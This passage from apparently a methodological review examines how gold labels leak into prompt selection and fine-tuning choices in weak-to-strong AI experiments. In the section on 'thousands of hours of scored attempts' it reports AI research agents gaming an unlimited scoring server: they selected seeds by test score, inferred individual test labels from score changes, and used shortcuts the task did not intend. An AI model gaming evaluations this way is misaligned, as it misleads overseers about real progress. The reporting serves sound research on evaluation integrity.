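The prompt that scores highest on gold-labelled examples may do so because it is a better prompt, because it was lucky on those examples, or both. Testing it on fresh examples removes the part of the score due to luck, called optimism, but not the gain from choosing a better prompt. An experimenter without gold labels could not have got that gain in this way.

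The size of each part follows from some simple arithmetic. Suppose there are 16 prompts whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of s = 4 points. The experimenter scores each on about 100 gold-labelled examples. At an accuracy of 80%, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of e = 4 points. The measured scores then vary more than the true accuracies do, with a standard deviation of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores

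$$1.77 \times \sqrt{s^2 + e^2} \approx 10$$

points above the average prompt. The real share of this lead is the share of the variance that comes from true differences:

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2} = \frac{16}{32} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

About 5 points of the apparent gain are real, and the other 5 are an overestimate. The truly best of the 16 prompts would be about 7 points above average, so the experimenter gets about 5 of those 7 points.

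With more gold labels, optimism shrinks and the real gain grows. The table repeats the calculation for different numbers of labels, with all values in points above the average prompt.

| Gold labels used to choose | Winner's score | Real gain | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15.8 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 400 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| 1,600 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 0.4 |

This assumes that true accuracies and chance errors both follow normal distributions, that every prompt's score is equally noisy, and that the errors are independent. Independence is the least realistic assumption because the experimenter normally tests all the prompts on the same questions. If the questions happen to be easy, every score rises, which doesn't affect the choice. If half of the error variance with 100 labels is shared in this way, the winner scores about 8.7 points above average, of which 5.8 are real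 and 2.9 are optimism.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested a version of this arithmetic that allows for shared errors. Language models rewrote their own instructions, and Hu and Tang scored every rewrite both on the examples used for choosing and on 600 held-out examples. Across nine settings, with 8 to 256 examples for choosing, the predicted real share differed from the observed one by 0.064 on average. The formula overestimated the real share where a few rewrites were disastrous. That makes sense, because terrible prompts increase the spread of true accuracies without making the top prompts any better.

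Researchers need separate test data even when they choose between prompts without changing the model's weights. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that comparing prompts and choosing one on the same data introduces bias, whether or not the model learns anything.

### Do newer models show the same pattern?

Perez and colleagues' models are now very old, but recent experiments with newer ones have also found both optimism and real gain.

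In their main study, Hu and Tang repeatedly rewrote the instructions for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, keeping a new instruction whenever it scored better. When they used the same 16 examples to choose in every round, the final instruction's score on those examples was 13 to 20 points higher than its held-out accuracy. With 256 examples, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The gain in held-out accuracy grew with the number of examples for sorting questions by type, but not for grade-school mathematics, so the steady growth in the table isn't guaranteed.

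Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, used GPT-5 to revise prompts for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, and chose among the revisions on 14 to 32 gold-labelled examples. In the 17 runs that ended with a revised prompt, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on average on those examples and by 5.2 points on fresh ones. In three of the 12 runs where it rose on the examples used for choosing, it fell on the fresh ones. (GPT-5 also saw those examples while revising the prompts, so choosing may not explain the whole difference.)

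Leakage can inflate accuracy much more when gold answers help to write the prompt as well as choose it. In a separate check by Mitra and Mahmud, accuracy was 95.3% when the optimiser had access to the test examples and 73.4% when it did not.

Small validation sets can also fail to show which prompt is better. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes two sets of prompts that each got 16 of 24 examples right but differed by 8.3 points on 120 held-out examples. In *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026), nine variants of a prompting method scored about 9 points lower on the test set than in validation. The variant with the best validation score, 87.2%, got 75.5% on the test set, which was below the median.

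Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, used far more gold labels to choose the prompt. They put the same examples in the prompt in 128 different orders, chose an order by its accuracy on 1,000 gold-labelled questions, and then measured accuracy on 500 other questions. Averaged over 12 small open models and three datasets for sorting texts by topic or place, the chosen order was 4.6 points more accurate than the average order. Without one extreme case, in which a Llama model went from 33% to 64%, the gain was 3.8 points. The gain is real because the test questions played no part in the choice.

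Choosing the order on the test questions themselves added only another 1.0 point. On grade-school mathematics, the real gain was 1.7 points, and choosing on the test questions added another 2.1. This extra gain comes partly from luck and partly from orders that really were slightly better. About 250 gold labels were enough to get most of the benefit, but Perez and colleagues tried at most 40.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, reports similar evidence from outside language models. Across about 2,000 tabular datasets, using test results to choose between model configurations inflated scores by 0.04 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The part due to chance shrank as the datasets grew, but some inflation remained even with 100,000 rows, because some configurations really were better than others.

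None of these studies chose prompts for a frontier model. If such models are less sensitive to the prompt, s is smaller and choosing a prompt brings less real gain. Optimism doesn't necessarily shrink with s, because even identical prompts can get different scores by chance.

### The value of supervision comes out too low

Choosing the prompt with gold labels raises the prompting score, partly because the chosen prompt is better and partly because the score overestimates how well it performs. The comparison therefore underestimates the value of supervision, unless gold labels raise the fine-tuned student's score by as much.

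Suppose the average prompt scores 75% and the student reaches 78% after fine-tuning, so the value of supervision is +3 points. The experimenter tries 16 prompts on 100 gold-labelled examples and reports the best prompt's score on those same examples, which is about 85%. The value of supervision now appears to be −7 points. On fresh examples the same prompt scores 80%, which gives a value of −2 points, so fine-tuning still looks harmful.

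A fresh test set, the usual remedy, is therefore not enough to make the comparison fair. Choosing the prompt with 1,600 gold labels almost eliminates optimism, but it also raises the fresh-test score to about 82% and lowers the value of supervision to −4. The reported accuracy is almost exactly right for that prompt, but the baseline is further than ever from what someone without gold labels could expect to reach.

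Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that researchers should evaluate the whole procedure of searching for a prompt and then using it, not just the winning prompt. Their method keeps a fixed shortlist of prompts and repeatedly splits a separate pool of examples in two. It uses one part to give better prompts more weight and the other to measure how well the weighted mix performs, then averages the results over many splits. This removes the optimistic bias without relying on a single split, but the score still includes the real gain from using gold labels to decide which prompts count most.

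Whether a real gain counts as bias depends on the question being studied. An engineer who has 100 gold labels can legitimately use them to choose a prompt, and then the 5 points belong in the baseline. But the engineer could also use those labels to help the student, for example by fine-tuning on them, so in a fair comparison both methods must have access to them. Weak-to-strong experiments imitate a situation in which there are no gold labels for choosing a prompt.

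The zero-shot baselines with "highly optimised" prompts in some weak-to-strong and unsupervised work are hard to interpret for this reason. Optimising the prompt keeps a neglected baseline from making supervision look too good. But if the researchers used gold accuracy to optimise it, the baseline may make supervision look too weak. Readers need to know how many prompts the researchers tried, and how many gold labels they used to compare them, to judge the size of the effect. Perez and colleagues recommend reporting every prompt considered and how the final one was chosen, and counting validation examples as part of a method's data. They also warn against reusing settings that earlier researchers tuned on the same benchmark. A prompt copied from an earlier paper can reflect gold labels even if the person copying it never looks at one.

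Gold labels can also leak into the controls. If an experimenter draws several sets of random labels and keeps the one with the highest gold accuracy, that set may just be the one with the most correct labels. The random-label control then looks too strong, and the weak labels seem to carry less information than they do.

### Choosing a prompt without gold labels for the task

An experimenter who can't use gold labels for the target task can still use gold labels from other tasks. DeepMind did this with Flamingo, a model that takes images and video as well as text. It used five of its 16 benchmarks to make design decisions and warned that the scores on those five might be biased. It kept all the evaluation settings fixed when measuring performance on the other 11, so the gold labels for those benchmarks did not influence the design decisions. Perez and colleagues call this approach multi-distribution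 few-shot learning.

How much a prompt gains from this depends on what carries over between tasks. The best order of examples apparently doesn't carry over. When Li and colleagues used the best order for one set of mathematics problems on another set, accuracy was about the same as with a random order. The general style of a prompt seems to carry over better. Schick and Schütze (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, compared 23 prompts on each of three text-classification tasks. On average, prompts phrased as a question did best on every task, and prompts with no wording of their own did worst. An experimenter could therefore reasonably use other tasks to choose the style, but should report the average over several orders.

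Replying to Perez and colleagues, Schick and Schütze argue that a method that can combine several prompts doesn't need to find the best one. Their method, pattern-exploiting training (PET), fine-tunes a separate copy of a model with each prompt on a few gold-labelled examples. The copies together label a larger set of unlabelled examples, and a final model trains on those labels. With 10 or 100 gold labels, PET beat even the best individual prompt. Four good prompts worked nearly as well as 23, and adding many nonsense prompts did little harm.

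They also tested PET on RAFT, a benchmark of 11 practical tasks with only 50 labelled examples per task and hidden test labels. PET scored 69.6, compared with 62.7 for GPT-3 with a prompt and 73.5 for non-experts.

This is good evidence that a method can do well without a large validation set. It is weaker support for prompting in the sense relevant here, because PET changes the model's weights and trains on gold labels. An experimenter can still borrow PET's idea of combining prompts by averaging the model's answers over several prompts fixed in advance, which avoids having to choose one. This may not always improve accuracy. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, the best prompt already solved every held-out item that any of the seven alternatives solved, so no way of combining them could have beaten it.

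Another possibility is to judge a prompt by the answers it produces, without checking whether they are correct. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, noticed that bad prompts often make a model give nearly the same answer to everything. To detect this, they had the model write its own test inputs and threw away the labels it gave them. They then measured how evenly each prompt spread the model's answers over the possible labels. If a prompt leads the model to give label v for a fraction q<sub>v</sub> of the inputs, its global entropy is

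$$\text{GlobalE} = -\sum_{v} q_v \log q_v.$$

The entropy of the model's predicted labels is zero if the model always gives the same answer, and highest if it uses every label equally often. A second score, local entropy, is the average entropy of the model's label probabilities for each input. It penalises prompts that make the model overconfident on every input.

Lu and colleagues ranked up to 24 orders of the examples in this way and averaged the accuracy of the top four. Over 11 text-classification tasks and several model sizes, global entropy improved accuracy by 13% in relative terms and local entropy by 9.6%. With GPT-2 at 1.5 billion parameters, global entropy raised average accuracy from about 62% to 69%, while choosing the top four orders with gold labels gave 75%. The improvement was much smaller with the largest GPT-3 model, where global entropy raised average accuracy from 81%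 to 82% and choosing with gold labels gave 84%.

Global entropy also assumes that the correct answers are spread fairly evenly over the labels. This is harmless on a balanced benchmark, but on a task where only 5% of the correct answers are "true", it would favour prompts that lead the model to answer "true" far too often. Gold labels may also have slightly influenced the selection, since Lu and colleagues decided to keep four orders after preliminary experiments on how well different numbers of orders performed.

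A model's confidence can also help to choose the examples in its prompt. In *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting*, Wan, Sun and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM models answer unlabelled questions zero-shot. For classification tasks, they chose the answers with the lowest entropy, with every possible label represented, and put them in the prompt as solved examples. As few as 64 unlabelled questions were enough. Across more than 40 tasks, these prompts did considerably better than ordinary zero-shot prompting and often matched or beat prompts with gold examples. The bootstrapping that Shrivastava and colleagues tested on Llama models works similarly. Canavan and colleagues treat such bootstrapped prompts as unsupervised and the gold few-shot prompt as a ceiling, so readers can see which prompting scores depended on gold labels.

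In a weak-to-strong experiment, the experimenter already has weak labels, and it would be within the rules to choose the prompt whose answers agree with them most often. EleutherAI similarly used weak labels to decide when to stop training. Suppose the task is true-or-false and the supervisor makes random errors 30% of the time. If one prompt is 10 points more accurate than another, it agrees with the weak labels only 4 points more often, so the difference is harder to detect. But weak labels are usually plentiful. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, choosing among the 16 prompts with 2,000 weak labels would work about as well as choosing with 220 gold labels.

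Real supervisors make systematic errors, however, and a prompt that leads the strong model to repeat them will agree with the weak labels more often than a better prompt would. The experimenter can measure the lost accuracy afterwards by comparing the chosen prompt with the best one on gold labels, as long as the result doesn't change which prompt is compared with fine-tuning.

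## What happens when gold labels are used to choose the fine-tuning run?

Fine-tuning a model requires choosing a learning rate, a number of passes through the data, a random seed (which sets, for example, the order of the training examples) and a point at which to stop. Each combination produces a slightly different student. If the experimenter reports the student that scores best on gold labels, the result benefits from information that the weak labels could not provide. The stopping point is the best-studied of these choices because a student's accuracy can rise and then fall within a single training run.

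### Why a student gets better and then worse

Fine-tuning on weak labels trains the student to give the supervisor's answer, whether or not it is right. Because the supervisor is usually right on most examples, a strong model can predict many of its answers just by doing the task correctly. To match the labels any better, the model has to learn to predict the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited weak labels, plain fine-tuning should make the student imitate the supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero.

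They saw the start of this in their experiments when the student was much stronger than the supervisor. The student's accuracy often rose at first, then began to drop well before it had seen every training example once. Ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises particular examples over many passes, can't explain a drop that early. When the two models were closer in ability, accuracy typically kept rising until the end of training.

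How much a student copies its supervisor's errors depends on whether it can predict them. Burns and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal representations of science questions. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly and ended up little better than the supervisor. In another, they made equally inaccurate weak labels by flipping gold labels at random. The student then did far better than its labels, because the errors had no pattern to learn.

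Pretraining temporarily helps keep a model from learning the errors in weak labels. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on weak labels and tracked how well each version predicted the weak and gold labels. Versions pretrained on little text fitted the weak labels faster than the gold ones and had difficulty becoming more accurate than the labels they were trained on. The standard version, pretrained on about 100 billion words, was better at predicting the gold labels early in training, though it was not trained on them. With further training, its predictions moved towards the weak labels.

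*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that a simplified student with abundant data fits all the correctly labelled examples at some early point in training, and that stopping there can make it better than its supervisor. It also finds that early stopping isn't strictly necessary when data are more limited, so the size of the effect probably varies a good deal between experiments.

### How much gold early stopping adds

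Burns and colleagues measured how much a student would gain if training stopped when its accuracy on gold test labels was highest. In reward modelling, their chatbot-reply task, this raised PGR by about 5 percentage points over the student at the end of training. On the language benchmarks, it raised PGR by 15 points over the student at the end of training and by 10 points over a student whose stopping point was chosen with weak labels.

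How much accuracy these points of PGR represent depends on the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. In the invented example from the first section, the supervisor was right 60% of the time and the ceiling was 90%, a gap of 30 points, so 10 points of PGR equal 3 points of accuracy. If the student scores 78% when the experimenter uses weak labels to decide when to stop training, it scores 81% when the experimenter uses gold labels. Zero-shot prompting scored 80%, so the value of supervision changes from −2 points to +1, and the experiment appears to show that the weak labels helped.

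In reward modelling, using gold labels to decide when to stop added about 5 percentage points to the PGR. That is a relative gain of about half, since plain fine-tuning usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues also tried first training the student to predict the text of the chats, without the preference labels. Combined with gold stopping, this gave a PGR of 30–40%, which would put reward modelling level with their other tasks. They present this only as an illustration of what better stopping might achieve.

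As with prompts, part of the gain from choosing with gold labels is luck, and Burns and colleagues note that their best accuracies may be slightly overstated for this reason. Most of the gain could still be real, because a student that stops training before it starts copying the weak labels' errors will also do better on new questions.

The confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own answers, makes the stopping point less important. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, stopping based on gold labels beat stopping based on weak labels by 15 points of PGR with plain fine-tuning, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss. Gold-label leakage therefore most helps the fine-tuning methods whose students would otherwise copy the most errors, and it can make a fragile method look almost as good as a robust one.

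Burns and colleagues say plainly that gold early stopping "does not constitute a valid method", and they didn't use it for their headline results. On the language benchmarks they stopped training according to accuracy on held-out weak labels. On chess and reward modelling they trained for a fixed number of passes, five and one respectively. (If five passes were too many for the chess students with very weak supervisors, that may be part of why some of them did worse than zero-shot prompting.)

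They also limited how far gold labels could influence their other choices. They tuned their methods' settings without GPT-4, their largest student, using only smaller models and 8 of the 22 language datasets. This matters because they scored students against gold labels many times while developing their methods, and they tried about a dozen other ideas that didn't make it into the main results. The confidence loss is in the paper because it did well in some of those tests. But its results for GPT-4 on the held-out datasets don't depend on gold labels for those datasets, so they are the most trustworthy in the paper. Perez and colleagues would call tuning on some datasets and testing on others the multi-distribution setting.

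### What weak labels can and can't select

Stopping on weak labels is within the rules, but it measures agreement with the supervisor instead of accuracy. The two can move in opposite directions. As before, let W be the supervisor's accuracy and S the student's. Write g for the share of questions the student gets right among those the supervisor got right, and h for the share it gets right among those the supervisor got wrong. On a true-or-false task, a student that is wrong where the supervisor is wrong agrees with it, so

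$$S = Wg + (1-W)h, \qquad \text{agreement} = Wg + (1-W)(1-h).$$

Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time. Early in training, the student is right on 90% of the questions the supervisor got right and on 50% of those it got wrong. The student's accuracy and its agreement with the supervisor are both 78%. Later, after the student has learned to copy some of the supervisor's errors, the figures are 95% and 30%. Its accuracy has fallen to 75.5%, but its agreement has risen to 87.5%. An experimenter who validates on weak labels will therefore pick the later student, even though it is less accurate.

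The formula also gives a quick check for copying. If a student agrees with its supervisor on more questions than the supervisor got right, the student must share some of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning often produced students like this.

Weak-label stopping still captured roughly a third of the benefit of gold stopping on the language benchmarks in these experiments (5 of the 15 points). Presumably it detects when a student has begun to memorise individual examples, since that also lowers agreement with the weak labels on new examples. Predictable mistakes in the weak labels go undetected when the student learns them.

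Zhu and colleagues tested validation on weak labels much more directly. They studied an older kind of weak supervision, in which the labels come from simple rules. One rule for film reviews marks a review as positive if it contains "beautiful", "handsome" or "talented". They used eight English datasets: one for news topics, two for the sentiment of reviews, one for types of question, two for relations between things mentioned in a text, and two for finding names. Where several rules applied to an example, a majority vote decided its label. The accuracy of the resulting labels ranged from 55% to 81% across the six classification datasets.

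They compared five methods. One was plain fine-tuning on the weak labels. The others tried to cope with the errors, for example by giving suspicious examples less weight or by training the model on its own confident predictions. All five used RoBERTa, and Zhu and colleagues chose the settings and the stopping point in three ways:

| How they chose the run | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on validation examples with gold labels | Every method beat the weak labels, and the more elaborate methods did best |
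| Agreement with weak labels on the same examples | The methods barely beat the weak labels |
| No validation, with settings drawn at random | About as good as choosing with weak labels |

The gains that earlier papers reported for these methods depended almost entirely on gold labels that were not used directly in training. Using weak labels to choose the fine-tuning run was no better than choosing at random. (Two of the methods need validation examples during training, so they do not appear in the last row.)

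Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a theoretical reason to expect this kind of difficulty. They study a related choice, which of several weak supervisors a student should learn from, and construct two possible worlds with the same inputs, supervisors' labels and trained students but different correct answers. In one world, training on the first supervisor's labels gives a student whose mean squared error is 1 higher than the supervisor's, and in the other it is 3 lower. These results are swapped for the second supervisor. No amount of unlabelled data or number of trained students can show which world the experimenter is in.

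However, a small number of gold labels can be enough to choose between supervisors. Li and Cai prove that the number needed grows with the number of candidate supervisors, not with the size of the student's internal representation. Their proofs cover students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, so they don't apply to full fine-tuning of a language model. They also don't rule out using outside knowledge, such as how the supervisor was trained. Still, the proofs help explain why a few gold labels can be so useful for selection, and therefore why leaking them can matter so much.

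### Training on the gold labels instead

If gold labels are available for choosing a run, the experimenter could also train on them. Zhu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning RoBERTa on only the gold-labelled validation examples. With the full validation sets, which ranged from under 200 to 12,000 examples, this beat all the weak-label methods in almost every case.

Most of those sets are far larger than anyone short of labels would have, so they repeated the comparison with fewer labels. They used the same gold labels either to choose a run of COSINE, one of the strongest weak-label methods, or to train a model directly. Direct training used settings fixed in advance and always ran for 6,000 steps, so it needed no further examples for choosing a run. With fewer than five gold labels per class, COSINE did better. With ten per class, direct training was already better on three of the four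 text-classification datasets, and 10 to 20 per class were often enough on the two relation datasets. Direct training needed only 50 sentences on one of the name-finding datasets and 400 on the other, where 400 is just 0.3% of the number of weakly labelled sentences that COSINE trained on.

Zhu and colleagues also propose a baseline that uses both kinds of label, in which a model trains first on the weak labels and then on the few gold ones. After this second step, plain fine-tuning did about as well as the elaborate methods or better, even with only five gold labels per class. With 50 per class, starting with weak labels improved the result by less than 1% over gold labels alone on six of the eight datasets.

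The second step works by correcting the supervisor's mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues varied how many of the gold labels agreed with the weak ones, performance was best at about half and dropped substantially above 70%. A gold label that matches the weak label adds little, and may reinforce a bias that happened to give the right answer.

Burns and colleagues report one comparable result for large models. A simple classifier trained with gold labels on the strong model's internal activations was right 72% of the time. Accuracy rose to 78% when they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the same kind of classifier with gold labels, so the weak labels had made the right answers easier to extract from the model. But fine-tuning the model directly on the gold labels gave 82%, so this was again the most effective way to use them.

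### How far does this carry over to modern experiments?

In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that Zhu and colleagues' datasets were too easy. They first repeated the comparison on six of the usual benchmarks and got similar results. On four of the six, training directly on fewer than 200 gold labels matched the better of two alternatives, training on weak labels alone or on weak labels and then gold ones.

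They then built a benchmark of datasets with more classes, uneven classes, or texts that need expert knowledge. On two of these datasets, bank customers' queries and product reviews, direct training needed more than 1,000 gold labels to catch up. On a third, unfair clauses in terms of service, the 200 available labels were not enough. On a dataset about chemicals and proteins, improving some of the rules with advice from a neuroscience student roughly doubled the number of gold labels that direct training needed, from 800 to 1,600 on one measure.

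Part of the difference comes from counting labels in total instead of per class. The bank queries fall into 77 classes and the product reviews into 31, so 1,000 labels are about 13 per class for the queries and 32 for the reviews. Direct training still hadn't caught up with 1,000 labels on either dataset, so Zhu and colleagues' figure of about ten per class was too low for these harder tasks. The bank queries had only 1,000 gold labels to train on, so the results don't show how many more it would have taken. Zhang and colleagues also kept using gold labels to decide when to stop training on weak ones, so their results show that weak labels can help a lot when gold labels are also available, but not that the methods work without any.

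This research differs from weak-to-strong experiments in bigger ways. RoBERTa is tiny by current standards and has learned much less about the task before fine-tuning. A keyword rule also makes different mistakes from a small language model. It is wrong in the same way every time its keyword appears, and a student can learn that pattern very quickly. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller ones did, which suggests that the stopping point may matter less as students get stronger. But they also saw the clearest drops in accuracy when the student was far stronger than the supervisor, which is the case weak-to-strong research is about.

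Zhu and colleagues' strongest claim, that weak supervision fails without gold labels for selection, doesn't seem to hold for large language models. Burns and colleagues used weak labels to decide when to stop training and still recovered about half the gap on the language benchmarks. But this result compares the students only with their supervisor. With plain fine-tuning, the largest students more or less failed to beat a good prompt.

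Their way of counting gold labels does carry over. If a fine-tuning method uses 50 gold labels to choose when to stop, the alternative should get 50 too. For RoBERTa, the natural way to use them was direct fine-tuning. With a modern model, the experimenter can put them in the prompt. On many tasks, Burns and colleagues' largest models were already competitive with full gold fine-tuning when given five gold examples in a prompt, so a prompt with 50 is likely to be a strong baseline.

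### Thousands of hours of scored attempts

Hiding the gold labels is not enough if the experimenter can keep scoring runs against them. The clearest example is an experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which AI agents searched for better weak-to-strong methods. The strong student was a Qwen base model with 4 billion parameters, and the weak supervisor was a Qwen chat model with half a billion. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, trained students and shared their findings. The agents reached the PGR of 0.97 mentioned earlier, against 0.23 for people, on a dataset of chatbot replies after 800 hours of combined work.

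Wen and colleagues removed all the gold labels from the agents' working environment. To test a method, an agent sent the student's predictions to a server, which returned the PGR on the test questions. Agents could do this any number of times. The researchers acknowledge that "essentially our test set is a validation set".

Every score computed from gold labels reveals some information about them. Suppose two student models trained with different random seeds give different answers to 100 of the test questions. The model with the higher score is right on more of those 100, so an agent that keeps it has used gold labels to choose between the two sets of answers, even though it never saw the labels themselves. One such choice reveals very little, but the information accumulates over hundreds of successive choices.

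Some of the agents did this systematically. In what Wen and colleagues call an extreme case, an agent trained students with many random seeds, used the one that scored best to train the next generation of students, and then repeated the process. The selection affected both which student the agent reported and the labels that later students learned from, so part of the training signal came from gold labels, by way of the score. Agents also worked out some individual test labels by watching how the score changed in response to their submissions.

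According to Wen and colleagues, limiting the number of submissions suppressed this behaviour only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents just used their submissions more carefully.

Luck could account for some of the 0.97, but far too little to explain the rise from 0.23. Suppose 100 students all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each is scored on the same 2,000 test questions. If their scores varied independently, the best score would be about 2 points too high. The real error would be smaller, because students trained by the same method get many of the same questions right. With a gap of 10 points between supervisor and ceiling, 2 points are worth 0.2 of PGR, which is nearly as much as the people achieved in total.

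In some cases, the agents' methods also did fairly well on data they had not been developed on. Anthropic reports that the best one reached a PGR of 0.94 in judging solutions to mathematics problems and 0.47 in judging computer code, about twice the human baseline for code. The second method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made things worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the strong student's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker for code, so its PGR elsewhere may come more from what the strong student could already do than from the weak labels. They allowed tuning of the methods' settings on the new datasets, so these figures may also reflect some selection.

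Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4 at production scale, using Anthropic's training system, and held-out performance improved by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. This is only weak evidence that the original score was inflated, because they tried a single method, which had scored 0.78 in the search, not 0.97. They also suspect that they did not get preferences out of the larger model well. But they say that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they work with, and choosing by test score will favour methods that do this.

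Other shortcuts had nothing to do with weak supervision. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. But unlimited scoring still affected the methods that remained, because the agents had used those scores to decide what to try next.

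Later work from the same group has a better design. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and flattery in small models. They hid one benchmark from the agents and used it to pick which of the leading methods to examine further. They call this benchmark a validation set because they selected on it, and their test is a separate audit that they didn't use for selection. They also warn that the agents' best score is biased upwards because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores.

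In their monitoring, they flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those were attempts to get a better score by running the same thing again. Re-running was the only form of cheating that ever worked, and it put just one method among the top three for its problem. Human researchers can make the same kind of selection on a smaller scale without thinking of it as cheating, for example by training a student with five seeds because the first result looked disappointing and then reporting the best result.

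### The value of supervision comes out too high

Choosing the fine-tuning run with gold labels raises the student's score but not the prompting score, so the comparison overestimates the value of supervision. Choosing the prompt with gold labels makes the comparison underestimate it. Using gold labels for both choices doesn't guarantee a fair result, because the two biases would cancel only by coincidence. In the example above, using gold labels to decide when to stop training added 3 points to the student's score. In the earlier example, using 100 gold labels to choose among 16 prompts added about 10 points to the prompting score, half of which were real improvement.

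The strong ceiling is an exception, because it is supposed to show what the student could do with gold labels. Choosing its stopping point on a gold-labelled validation set is therefore legitimate. An experimenter who stops the student on weak labels will report a lower, more accurate PGR by tuning the ceiling carefully than by neglecting it. The value of supervision in percentage points does not change, since its calculation doesn't use the ceiling.

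If the experimenter avoids gold labels by training the student for an arbitrary number of passes, the student may end up well past its best point, and supervision will then look less useful than it would with competent tuning. Taking the stopping rule from other tasks, as Burns and colleagues did with their other settings, reduces this risk without using any gold labels for the task being tested. The experimenter has to fix any stopping rule before looking at the student's gold accuracy, because changing it after a disappointing result would mean using the gold labels to choose the run.

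## How much does unequal effort on prompts and training change the result?

A comparison can be unfair even if no gold labels leak, because researchers often work harder on one method than on the other. If they tune the training carefully but use the first prompt they wrote, they overestimate the value of supervision, since a better prompt would have narrowed the gap. They underestimate it if they spend weeks on the prompt and then fine-tune once with default settings.

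### A chemistry model with two prompts

Malikussaid and Nuha (2025), in *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis*, fine-tuned Magistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, to design molecules and plan how to make them. They tested it with a basic and an optimised prompt, both before and after fine-tuning. One of their measures was chemical validity, the share of proposed molecules that could exist. (A molecule fails if, say, one of its carbon atoms has five bonds.)

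| Chemical validity | Basic prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 15.7% | 50.6% |
| After fine-tuning | 72.1% | 97.4% |

Fine-tuning adds 56 points if the original and fine-tuned models both get the basic prompt, and 47 if both get the optimised one. The gain shrinks to 22 points if only the original model gets the optimised prompt, and grows to 82 if only the fine-tuned model gets it.

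The basic prompt was probably too weak to be a useful baseline. It seems to have contained only the task, because the fine-tuned model's scores with it are identical to its scores with a "task only" prompt in another of the paper's tests. If so, the original model wasn't told what format to use. Only 12.3% of its answers were in the required format, compared with 54.0% with the optimised prompt, which specified the format. Fine-tuning also teaches the format, through thousands of examples, so some of its apparent benefit comes from information that a few lines of instructions could have provided.

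A better prompt doesn't always shrink the gain from fine-tuning, though. Malikussaid and Nuha also measured how often the model's plans for making a molecule were feasible. Fine-tuning raised this from 8.4% to 51.2% with the basic prompt and from 26.6% to 74.4% with the optimised one, so the gain was 5 points larger with the better prompt. Readers therefore can't apply a standard correction to a published gain over a poor prompt.

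Even the 47-point figure doesn't come from equal effort on prompting and training. The researchers searched over eight training settings, with 36,864 possible combinations, but don't report how many they tried. The optimised prompt came from their earlier project, which used a fine-tuned version of a different, smaller model. A prompt developed for the original Magistral Small might have scored higher than 50.6%.

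The training labels were good rather than weak. The full dataset had 30,820 examples from curated sources, and trained chemists reviewed the doubtful entries. Weak labels would presumably have lowered the fine-tuned model's score, while the better prompt would still have added 35 points to the original model's validity. In a weak-to-strong experiment, a neglected prompt could therefore account for an even larger share of the apparent gain from fine-tuning.

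### Verilog models that need different prompts

In *VeriInteresting*, Collini, Hennessee and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on writing Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, using ten prompting methods on each model. The methods included asking for a structured answer or step-by-step reasoning and having the model rewrite the specification first, and half of them included three solved examples. They then compared fine-tuned models given the benchmark's plain prompt with base models given their strongest prompt.

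This design favours prompting, and their full results show by how much. One of the fine-tuned models was VeriReason-7B, from a family they describe as built on models such as Qwen2.5-Coder. The table shows its lead, in percentage points, over the Qwen2.5-Coder model of the same size in the share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts.

| Prompts | VeriThoughts benchmark | VerilogEval benchmark |
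|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt for both models | +4.7 | +9.7 |
| Best prompt for the base model only | −2.9 | −0.7 |
| Best prompt for each model | +3.3 | +1.7 |

Fine-tuning looks clearly useful in the first row, slightly harmful in the second and slightly useful in the third. The best prompts are the ones that scored highest on the benchmark itself, so the scores in the last two rows also reflect some of the luck described earlier.

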